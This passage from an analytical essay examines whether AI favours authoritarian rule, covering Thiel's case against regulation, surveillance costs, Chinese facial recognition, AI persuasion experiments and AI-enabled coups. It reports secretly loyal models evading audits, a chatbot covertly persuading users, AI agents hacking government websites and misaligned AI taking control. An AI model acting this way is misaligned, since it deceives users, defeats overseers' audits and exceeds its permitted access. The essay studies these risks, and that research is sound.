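Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's language closes the debate, because nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed once people who want to regulate AI are cast as legionnaires of the Antichrist. When Thiel took his lectures to Rome in March 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted an article complaining that his description of the Antichrist applies to "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress". Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome* finds a "systematic distrust of every form of supranational governance" in his argument.

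That is fair to the lectures but a little unfair to the interview, in which Thiel accepted treaties if sceptics negotiate them. He has still not offered a standard that an AI rule could meet, even though a duty to publish safety tests concentrates far less power than a single authority over all the world's chips. Good intentions are no defence in Thiel's version either, because he expects the Antichrist to present himself as a great humanitarian. His warning therefore applies equally to sincere reformers and future tyrants, and does not help voters tell them apart.

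Other critics point to what Thiel owns. Palantir has been assisting the Trump administration's deportation campaign, according to an Associated Press report in the National Catholic Reporter. Lichtenberg writes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, proposes Thiel as a top candidate for the Antichrist because he has the wealth, influence and technology to help a state watch its citizens.

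Thiel, a founder of Palantir, has an interest in the conclusion, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Readers can work out for themselves whether controlling AI requires the police to watch keyboards. His interest matters more where they have to take his word. He ranks the world state above other dangers largely on what he calls his "intuition", and it is reasonable to discount that intuition because he might lose money if regulators disagreed with it. He may still be sincere. Massimo Faggioli, a church historian at Villanova University who called the July essay "extreme", is convinced that Thiel really believes these are the end times.

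Thiel likewise questions his opponents' motives. In private lectures in Nashville in autumn 2026, he said that Barack Obama and Pope Leo had taken up AI to boost their popularity, and that Leo wanted to distract people from the Church's child abuse scandals. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports these remarks from leaked recordings. Even if Thiel were right about both men, regulation might still be a good idea.

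It seems inconsistent for Thiel to fear a surveillance state while equipping one. He could answer that he fears a world state, and that people can at least flee a national government. But a later, worse government would inherit the surveillance tools, just as it would inherit a regulator's files. Palantir's business also shows that a government can buy new means of tracking people without any AI oversight regime. The more of that power governments acquire without regulating AI, the smaller the share of the total danger that comes from regulation.

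### Has the fear changed American policy?

One way to separate fear of tyranny from other reasons for opposing regulation is to imagine an oversight regime that nobody could capture. People who feared only tyranny would stop objecting, but those who thought the regime would slow economic growth, cost companies too much or let China get ahead would still oppose it. Free speech objections are closer to fear of tyranny, because people who don't want an agency deciding what chatbots may say are mostly worried about how the agency would use that power.

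Like Thiel, the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard have warned that regulation could hand power to governments or to a few firms. But the heads of the leading AI companies have moved away from Thiel's position. Tuddenham reports that when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported the idea.

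The United States government has repeatedly rejected international oversight of AI, in words similar to Thiel's. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a UN debate in September 2025 that his country totally rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios (2025) reported. A year later, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

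The reasons that officials attached to these phrases were mostly not about tyranny:

- **Sovereignty.** A U.S. government statement to the UN in 2025 insisted that AI governance respect national sovereignty, and also warned of restrictions that could hinder progress.
- **Growth.** In New Delhi in February 2026 Kratsios said that AI adoption could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged governments that June to see AI through "the lens of opportunity", as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. Trump told the General Assembly that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution.
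- **China.** The administration's AI Action Plan lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies as a key policy action, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.
- **Doubt about the danger.** CSIS also notes that Kratsios called existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction, an "ideological fixation". In September 2026 he told the Security Council that nothing justified pausing the technology or creating new global structures to limit it, Anadolu Agency reported.

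The sovereignty objection comes closest to Thiel's fear, but it concerns foreigners restricting America, and a government can defend its sovereignty so that it can mistreat its own citizens without interference. Trump said in the same speech that the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. Because that department prosecutes people, this would do little to reassure someone who mainly feared that the state would abuse its power over AI. Doubt about existential risk would be enough to explain the policy, since officials who think the disaster is imaginary have no reason to accept controls meant to prevent it, even if those controls carried no risk of tyranny.

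The dispute over state AI laws is a rough test of why people oppose regulation. In 2025 Republican lawmakers tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected the ban, and Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, later introduced a bill for a temporary moratorium, as Common Dreams reported. People who mainly fear concentrated power might be expected to favor state laws, because one faction would struggle to capture fifty legislatures and a company can move from California to Texas. Wanting to remove those laws fits better with a concern about cost or speed. But the test is not conclusive, because a libertarian may think state governments can be oppressive too, and a ban on regulation doesn't create a new regulator for anyone to capture.

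Thiel knows the people who make these decisions. Kratsios worked for Thiel's investment firm before joining the White House in 2017. Vice President JD Vance worked for another firm Thiel co-founded, and in 2022 Thiel gave $15 million to a group supporting Vance's Senate campaign. Daniel Rober, who chairs Catholic studies at Sacred Heart University, told the National Catholic Reporter that Thiel's influence on people like Vance should cause more concern than Thiel's own thought.

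These connections make it plausible that officials have heard the argument, but they don't show that it changed a decision. Trump told the UN that he rejected "the ideology of globalism" in 2018, long before the present dispute about AI. The fear of tyranny has probably given American officials some of their vocabulary, but nobody can yet show that it has had any other effect. Better evidence would be a memo or sworn testimony showing that an official gave up a rule they otherwise wanted because a later government might abuse it.

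Political spending is poor evidence of why people oppose AI regulation, because a donor who fears a world state and one who fears the cost of complying with new rules will often give to the same candidates. Opinion polls have the same weakness if they ask people whether they want AI regulated but not why.

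## Does AI strengthen authoritarian governments more than democracies?

AI would give a state the means to monitor every keystroke, as Thiel fears, but democracies can buy the same software as dictatorships. AI favours authoritarian regimes only if they gain more from it than democracies do, either against their own people or against rival countries. Even an equal gain could be bad for people living under those regimes, because a tool for finding people does more harm when the government is looking for dissidents.

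### The people a ruler depends on

No ruler can spy on, censor and arrest a whole population alone. About one percent of East Germans informed for the Stasi, the secret police, in addition to its full-time staff, according to *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a 2026 blog post by a researcher at OpenAI. In a country of about 16 million people, that meant some 160,000 informers. The Stasi had to recruit them and read their reports, and it could not be sure which of them were lying.

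Software could do much of this work. A language model can read private messages and pick out the ones that criticise the government, a job that used to require informers and censors. Needing fewer people who might object probably matters more to a ruler than saving on wages. The OpenAI researcher fears a bureaucracy of AI agents, loyal to whoever trains or instructs them, that "will not leak, whistleblow, or disobey an illegal order".

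In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel uses the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989 to show why disobedience matters. He says the East German regime collapsed because border guards refused to shoot people trying to cross. This simplifies what happened. A party spokesman had mistakenly announced that new travel rules applied immediately, crowds went to the crossings, and the guards had no clear orders. Still, the guards were armed and didn't shoot. An automated border would have followed its instructions for an unexpected crowd, and the officials who wrote those instructions would not have had to face the crowd.

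Human staff also know things that are not in their orders. The OpenAI researcher imagines AI agents replacing the staff of the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, and thinks current models could already do much of that work. The agency's leaders could then investigate their political enemies on a large scale. Each agent would see one taxpayer's file and might audit it honestly, with no way of knowing that the taxpayer was picked for political reasons. A human auditor who follows the news may notice that the people being audited all support the same party.

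An authoritarian regime has more to gain from obedient AI than a democracy does, because it gives more orders that decent people would refuse. But the same AI could help an elected leader become authoritarian, either gradually or through a coup, by replacing officials whose refusal to follow illegal orders is one of a democracy's checks. Patel proposes giving AI systems a robust moral sense of their own. That would help only where the ruler has to use somebody else's model, because a regime could train its own without that moral sense or strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

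### Data that nobody had time to read

Governments and companies already collect far more information than their staff can look at. Patel points out that the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches does not, under current law, cover data that people share with their bank, phone company or email provider. The government can buy such data in bulk without a warrant. In practice, people have been protected because no agency had the staff to go through it all.

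Patel's main example is closed-circuit television. He assumes that there are 100 million cameras in the United States and that an AI model looks at one frame from each of them every ten seconds. Each frame comes to 1,000 tokens, the small units into which a model divides its input, and the model costs 10 cents per million tokens. The sum goes as follows:

1. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so each camera supplies 3,153,600 frames.
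2. At 1,000 tokens a frame, that is about 3.15 billion tokens per camera.
3. At 10 cents per million tokens, each camera costs about $315 a year.
4. For 100 million cameras, the total is about $31.5 billion, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

This is about $92 per person in the country, less than the $140 Bostrom allowed for his "freedom tag". Patel also assumes the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year.

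| Years from now | All 100 million cameras | One camera |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $31.5 billion | $315 |
| 1 | $3.15 billion | $31.50 |
| 2 | $315 million | $3.15 |
| 3 | $31.5 million | 32 cents |
| 4 | $3.15 million | 3 cents |

He suggests that by 2030, understanding what is happening everywhere in the country might cost the government less than remodeling the White House. His argument holds even if prices fall more slowly. If they halved each year, the bill after four years would be about $2 billion, which a large government could easily afford.

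The calculation covers only the cost of processing images with a model. Many of the cameras belong to shops and householders, and somebody would have to connect them, transmit and store the video, and pay for the model's output on each frame and for police to act on it. The costs of cabling and policing do not fall tenfold every year. Patel also assumes that 1,000 tokens hold enough detail to be useful and that one frame every ten seconds is enough, although a person can walk past a doorbell camera in three seconds.

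Automated surveillance would also produce false alarms. A hundred million cameras, each sending a model one frame every ten seconds, would produce 864 billion frames a day. If the model raised a false alarm on one frame in a million, the police would get 864,000 false alarms daily. A democratic government that sent officers to respond to even a small share of them would soon face objections from newspapers, courts and voters.

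A government that doesn't answer to the people it arrests can tolerate a much less accurate surveillance system. *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018) describes a Palestinian labourer who posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer in October 2017, with the caption "Good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software misread the caption as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him, then released him once they realised the mistake. Israel holds competitive elections, but Palestinians in the West Bank can't vote in them. The case suggests that what matters is whether people under surveillance can remove the government watching them, and a democracy may also watch people who can't.

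The OpenAI researcher cites work by Lermen and colleagues showing that language models can identify the people behind anonymous data on a large scale. This may be a bigger threat than street cameras to people who criticise a government under a false name.

The same researcher argues that AI can scale up oversight of the government as well as surveillance by it, for example by monitoring how officials use their powers. Patel doubts that the two will balance, because he thinks AI gives everybody more leverage on the assets and authority they already have, and governments start with a monopoly on violence. Oversight also requires access to records. Courts and newspapers in a democracy can often get them and use AI to read them, while those in an authoritarian regime usually can't. So AI may make accountable governments easier to check and unaccountable ones harder to check.

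### Central planning and what dictators don't know

Harari argues that AI could make dictatorship more efficient than democracy. He describes democracies as spreading the work of processing information among many people and institutions, and dictatorships as concentrating it in one place. With twentieth-century technology, nobody at the centre could process all the information fast enough, which he gives as one reason the Soviet economy lagged so far behind the American one.

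Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, might reverse this because it generally works better with more data. Harari argues that a government that puts everything about a billion people into one database would have much better algorithms than one that respects privacy and has partial information about a million. For example, an authoritarian government could order everyone to have their DNA sequenced and to share their medical records, and so gain an immense advantage in medical research.

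A shortage of advanced chips has held Chinese AI developers back more than a shortage of data, and the leading language models learned largely from text on the public internet. The computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee therefore overstated the importance of data when he called it the new oil and China the new OPEC, a comparison cited in *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022). Democracies can also keep central databases. Denmark, which is near the top of V-Dem's ranking of democracies, has kept national health registers for decades.

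Central planners also relied on reports from people who had reasons to lie. A factory manager who will lose his job for missing a target has a reason to report that he met it, and a faster computer still produces a false total from false reports. Prices and elections collect information differently, because people reveal what they want when they spend money or vote.

Farrell and his co-authors make a similar argument about politics. Machine learning appeals to a ruler who can't trust his officials because it seems to show what people think without an election. But the data come from frightened people who write what is safe. Censors delete much of the rest, and the model is trained on what remains. The ruler mistakes his own propaganda for public opinion, and when he acts on it, people produce more of the same. AI can therefore "seriously undermine autocratic regimes by reinforcing their own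 ideologies and fantasies", a sentence that MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized* quoted shortly before the article came out.

Farrell and colleagues think AI also harms democratic debate, by spreading disinformation and by turning prejudices hidden in data into confident assertions. But if a welfare agency's software wrongly accuses people of fraud, a democracy has journalists and judges who can help correct the mistake, and an opposition with an interest in proving it. Under a dictatorship the bias may stay invisible, especially to the people at the top. Such a regime can still do harm, and the article's full title warns that AI "makes dictators more dangerous". A ruler who misjudges a neighbour's strength may start a war that a better-informed one would have avoided.

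Dictators had trouble getting good advice before AI. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, models how a rational dictator can end up in an information bubble. In the model, repression makes him safer for the moment but gives him more to lose if he ever falls. He then cares more about his subordinates' loyalty than their competence, so he gets worse advice and is more likely to make a serious mistake.

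AI could break that cycle, because a dictator might no longer have to choose between loyalty and competence. Software that follows orders could be as capable as a brilliant general without being a possible rival. It could also get some of its information from sources other than frightened people. For example, a satellite photograph of a wheat field does not depend on what the farm manager reports. The argument of Farrell and his co-authors is therefore stronger for questions about what people think than for things that can be measured from outside. Much also depends on whether a ruler would allow a model to produce reports that his policy was failing.

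### Facial recognition and protest in China

Economists have long expected authoritarian regimes to be bad at innovation, partly because inventors fear that the ruler will seize what they build. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition in China is an exception. They took 9,267 incidents of local unrest (protests, public demands and threats) between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They combined these with government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019, which included 28,023 contracts between AI firms and public security agencies, such as local police departments.

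Places with more unrest in one quarter bought more facial recognition in the next. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation went with a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones had desk jobs. This is the best evidence so far that AI can replace some of the people a ruler depends on, though here it replaced patrol officers rather than whole police forces.

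It is harder to tell whether the technology worked. Cities with more unrest buy more of it, so a simple comparison might make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. The researchers avoided this problem by using the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, thunder or rain can affect whether anyone protests in a particular city. They identified the weather conditions that tend to accompany more unrest, then checked whether those conditions had a smaller effect where the police had already bought a lot of AI.

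Where the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation larger, favourable weather had about a quarter less effect, bringing about 15 extra incidents, for example, instead of 20. With a larger stock of both AI and cameras, the effect fell by about half, but cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference either, which counts against the explanation that well-run cities simply have more technology and fewer protests.

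The main estimate is fairly imprecise. It is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in two of the four reported versions, and only at the 10% level in the others. The unrest data come from news reports, which are heavily censored in China, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of incident. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

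The regime's purchases also helped the industry. Two years after a firm won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Many of these were for commercial customers. Such firms were also three times as likely to start exporting. Police contracts probably helped partly by giving firms access to large amounts of government data, such as video from street cameras. These findings support Harari's point about data in at least one industry and weaken the argument that open societies will always innovate faster.

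Fewer protests may also have a drawback for the regime. Some scholars argue that reports of local unrest help China's central government learn what its local officials are doing wrong. A city that uses facial recognition to keep people off the streets also hides their complaints from Beijing. If so, buying the technology makes the regime safer in the short term but leaves it less informed about future problems, which is the trade-off the Chicago model describes.

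*AI-tocracy* studied one authoritarian country, so it can't show that AI helps such regimes more than democracies. For that one has to compare countries.

### Who buys surveillance technology

For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected records of 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The researchers separated buyers that were mature democracies from those that were autocracies or weak democracies.

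Democracies buy a lot of surveillance AI. Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies imported it in an average of 18.2 deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. But mature democracies are richer and import more of most things. When the researchers adjusted for wealth and distance, autocracies and weak democracies were about as likely as mature democracies to import surveillance AI, but less likely to import other advanced technology, such as robotics. Autocracies and weak democracies seem to want surveillance AI more than other new technology, though not more than mature democracies want it.

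The clearest difference is in China's exports. Compared with its exports of other advanced technology, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. US exports showed no such pattern. US firms might not disclose sales to embarrassing customers, but comparisons of China with the rest of the world gave similar results when the researchers excluded the United States.

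Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had more unrest. They did not buy more of other advanced technology in those years, and mature democracies showed no such pattern. The imports coincided with a decline in the quality of elections and other institutions. Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems had no similar decline.

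This fits the idea that strong institutions limit the harm, but doesn't prove it. A leader who has decided to crush the opposition may buy cameras and rig elections in the same year without the cameras making the rigging any easier. The number of deals also reveals little about how the buyers used the technology. One deal in the data was for security on the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and another helped Brazil's federal police seize a drug smuggler's assets.

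This debate usually gives weak democracies too little attention. Facial recognition may change little in a closed dictatorship, which already has informers and prisons. The government of a weak democracy can still lose an election, so it has more to gain than a dictatorship from identifying everyone at a protest, and it faces fewer institutions that could stop it than the government of a mature democracy does.

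### What the democracy indices can't settle

Democracy has declined as AI has spread, as one might expect if AI favoured authoritarian regimes. In the latest V-Dem report, Nord and colleagues count 44 countries becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. The number becoming more democratic fell from 27 to 18. About three quarters of the world's people now live in autocracies, up from half in 2005.

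Democracy began to decline before AI tools were widely used, so AI is unlikely to have caused the decline as a whole. The world average on V-Dem's liberal democracy index peaked in 2000 if countries are weighted by the size of their economies, in 2003 if they are weighted by population, and in 2012 if they count equally. Police forces began buying facial recognition in large quantities only in the 2010s, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

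AI could have made the later years worse. Of the 44 countries, 32 were increasing media censorship and 30 were repressing civil society, and AI can help with both. But the index measures how much censorship there is, not whether a person or a machine did it. Other causes are often easier to see. In the United States, the measure of the legislature's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, more than any other measure. A president and a compliant Congress can cause that without new technology.

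A better test would compare similar countries that acquired AI at different times and check whether their institutions got worse afterwards. *AI-tocracy* comes close to this within China. Annual rankings of countries are a weaker test because many things besides AI have changed since 2012.

### Can AI change what people believe?

A ruler who could persuade people would have less need to frighten them. Harari warned that if somebody learned to manipulate people's feelings reliably and cheaply, democratic politics would become "an emotional puppet show". Researchers have measured how persuasive AI is in conversation and how much of that effect remains in ordinary use.

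*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

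| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching involved practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

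AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations that contained more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were also bad at telling when their partner was making things up.

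Among the people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A government that used AI to change public opinion would probably have to repeat the conversations to sustain the change.

It would also have to get people to have these conversations. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary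 chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the real effect could be zero.

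The secret chatbot rarely got a chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. More exposure didn't seem to help. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings got over twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were a little less willing to keep using it.

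The researchers conclude that a company trying this would risk losing customers, and that outside auditors could catch it by checking what the chatbot says. Both protections are much weaker under an authoritarian regime. If the government approves every chatbot in the country, dissatisfied users can't switch to a better one, and anyone who audits the answers may end up in prison. The regime can also have chatbots raise politics openly and as often as it likes.

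But people who know that the government controls a chatbot may discount its blunt claims about the government, as they often do with state television. Neither experiment tested this, since all the participants lived in countries with competing sources of news. The experiments also didn't test what happens when a chatbot leaves things out. A chatbot that helps with homework and recipes but never mentions a massacre may help a regime more than one that defends it, because its users see nothing to make them suspicious.

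In a democracy, rival parties can use the same persuasive AI and partly cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. They also warn that power could go to whoever has the best systems, or to the companies that decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. An authoritarian government does not have to let anyone argue back, so it would probably keep more of the benefit.

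### From today's tools to much stronger AI

On the evidence so far, surveillance AI has given some authoritarian governments a limited advantage over their own people. The Chinese results are for police who used facial recognition software, with officers still making the arrests. Both the Chinese data and the export data end before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show what police would do with a model that reads every message and writes a report on its sender.

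The same numbers can't be extended to much stronger AI. Cutting the extra unrest that comes with favourable weather by a quarter is a matter of degree, but if machines could replace soldiers and police altogether, a regime could survive its own forces refusing to fire. Such refusals have ended regimes that had survived years of protest. No country has tried to rule this way, so there is no data to estimate the effect from.

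The weaknesses of dictatorship might not persist with more advanced AI either. Farrell and his co-authors were writing about systems that learn from what a frightened population says and does. A much more capable system might infer what people really think from how they spend their money or whom they avoid. Harari imagined a North Korean bracelet that detects anger when its wearer looks at a picture of Kim Jong Un. Like Caplan's brain scans, it could expose secret sceptics inside the party. But it might also produce so many false accusations that the regime would purge its most capable people.

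Police staffing may give the earliest warning that an authoritarian government no longer needs people who could refuse orders. *AI-tocracy* found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers after they bought AI. If an authoritarian government started to shrink its police and army while still putting down large protests, that would be much stronger evidence than any price forecast.

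## Is advanced AI safer in the hands of a democracy?

If machines can replace soldiers and police who might refuse an order, it matters even more who gives the orders. Many people would feel safer if an elected government gave them. One way to test whether they would be safer is to compare democracies and authoritarian regimes on four counts: how likely they are to abuse advanced AI at home, how they treat foreigners, how well they notice and correct mistakes, and whether their political systems would survive having such AI.

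### The case for democracies

How a leader uses power depends partly on how many supporters the leader needs. Political scientists call this selectorate theory, and Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, use it to argue that democracy will still be the best way to govern in a far future full of AI. Suppose a leader has $10 billion to spend on staying in power. A dictator who depends on 1,000 generals and officials can give each of them $10 million. A president who needs 25 million votes could give each voter only $400, so even a president no kinder than the dictator does better to spend the money on roads and hospitals, which everybody can use.

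Between elections, legislators, judges and officials can obstruct a democratic leader. A president who wants to use AI to read the opposition's messages may need money from the legislature and a warrant from a judge, and an official who thinks the plan is illegal can tell a newspaper. Any one of these people may fail to stop the plan, but the president has to get past all of them. An authoritarian ruler has usually chosen the judges and can close the newspaper.

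Democracies are also better at finding out that something has gone wrong. Around 1960, Chinese officials reported record harvests while tens of millions of people starved, and no newspaper could contradict them. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has ever happened in an independent democracy with a fairly free press. Goldstein and Salib point out that voters can see that things are going badly, and vote the government out, without knowing which policy is best. The two authors expect this to matter more in future, partly because a dictator who lived for centuries could keep a bad policy going for just as long.

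It is less clear whether democracies can correct mistakes about AI quickly enough. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had broken into websites of two US government bodies, the Department of Commerce and the financial regulator SEC, without the company noticing. Days later, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" pledge at the White House. Görgen (2026) complains in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the pledge leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Americans did at least learn about the break-ins, and they can vote for different politicians if they dislike the response, but the next presidential election is in 2028.

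Foreigners get much less protection, because they can't vote. Britain and France held free elections at home while ruling colonies by force. The documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that American agencies were collecting the communications of people all over the world, including citizens of allied democracies. The European Commission investigated what this meant for Europeans. Hendrix (2026) interviewed Paul Nemitz, who co-led that investigation, in *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship*.

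On the other hand, established democracies have almost never gone to war with each other, and a foreigner whom a democracy mistreats can sometimes get help from its courts or journalists. Few people under German or Soviet occupation had that option. So a democracy with advanced AI is probably safer for foreigners too, but by a smaller margin than for its own citizens, and the margin is smallest for people in countries that are neither democracies nor allies.

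### Checks that need people to carry them out

A court has no army, so it depends on officials, police officers and soldiers, who usually obey its rulings but sometimes help only by hesitating to obey someone else. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Enough members got into the building to vote against martial law within about three hours, and Yoon gave way before morning. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. If the troops had been machines that did exactly what the president told them, the members might never have reached the chamber.

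Allan Dafoe, a researcher quoted by 80,000 Hours, warned that AI could shift power from the public towards leaders and so make democracies "vulnerable to totalitarian backsliding, capture, and consolidation". In selectorate theory, this means a leader would need fewer supporters. The dictator in the example had to pay 1,000 generals and officials. With an automated army and civil service, a ruler might need only a few engineers, and an elected leader with the same machines could be tempted to govern without the support of 25 million voters.

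Speed is another problem. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that checks and balances evolved for things happening at human speed. If a court takes a year to decide whether a ministry is allowed to use AI in a particular way, the ministry may have reorganised itself around that use several times by then.

Goldstein and Salib reply to some of this. They discuss a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the rich share power because they fear revolution. Promising to share money isn't enough, since the rich could break the promise once the danger had passed. Giving poor people the vote makes the promise much harder to break. If AI made revolution hopeless, the rich would lose this reason for sharing power. Goldstein and Salib answer that ordinary people might instead become more dangerous, because weapons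 could become cheap, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world. They add that AI agents might have goals of their own and bargain with the ruler. Neither possibility is very comforting, since democracy would survive either because anybody could threaten mass murder or because the ruler had lost operator control.

Goldstein and Salib have a better reply to the argument about money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served people only because they needed people's work, and that a state living on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Goldstein and Salib think this misapplies research on oil states. A Gulf monarchy owns its oil and needs few of its citizens to extract it. If private citizens own the AI, the government depends on them for tax, and they can threaten to stop production. Goldstein and Salib also mention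 Norway, where the government still responds to voters despite the country's enormous oil wealth.

Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, which makes it a suitable example for an argument about AI that arrives in liberal countries. But Norway's government has always relied on human police and soldiers. A company that refuses to pay its taxes has hardly any power over a government that can send machines to seize its data centre, but it has some over a government that needs a court order and willing officers.

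### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how someone might exploit this. It describes three things that would make a coup easier once AI can do the jobs of the people rulers have always depended on.

One risk is a workforce of AI systems that are openly loyal to a single leader. Soldiers and civil servants in a democracy owe loyalty to the constitution or the law, and many have a duty to refuse illegal orders. Somebody has to decide whether the AI systems that replace them will have the same duty. If the systems obey the head of the institution instead, that person gains far more power than any predecessor had, without anybody breaking a rule.

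An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, meaning that it appears to work normally but covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group. People with access to its training could put the loyalty there. The most capable systems may also do much of the work of building their successors, so a disloyal system could pass its loyalty on to a later generation that the army uses. Outside testing may not reveal this. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), models trained to favour one politician mostly passed outside audits, though checks of the training data caught the problem. A government that buys a finished model without seeing its training data can't run those checks, so it may miss a secret loyalty.

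The last is exclusive access. A company usually has its best models for some time before it sells them, and a secret government project might never release its models. A few people could then have the equivalent of thousands of excellent strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while everyone who might oppose them had much weaker AI.

Different people would use these advantages differently:

- A head of state already commands the army and can often replace staff legally. The simplest route is to insist that new military and government systems obey the president or prime minister. AI could also help the leader to weaken courts and rivals gradually, with no obvious moment at which a coup takes place.
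- A general or senior official has less authority but may oversee how the army automates. Such a person could arrange to control some of its systems, though that would mean deceiving the head of state as well as the public.
- The head of an AI company has no army. But the company trains the models that everybody else relies on, so its head might give them a secret loyalty, or keep the strongest ones and use them to design and build weapons.

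Davidson and his co-authors note that a few battalions have been enough for a coup in the past, when the rest of the armed forces decided that resistance was pointless or stayed in their barracks. They consider the danger comparable in importance to AI systems seizing power for themselves, and think a coup in the country that leads in AI could be a step towards world domination.

The two dangers may also occur together. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *AI-Enabled Coups*, pointed out that to seize power, coup leaders would have to trust their AI systems and could hardly use human staff to keep those systems in check. If the systems were misaligned, the leaders would have given them control of the country.

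It is hard to know which route to extreme power concentration is most likely. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an authoritarian regime overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of a company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

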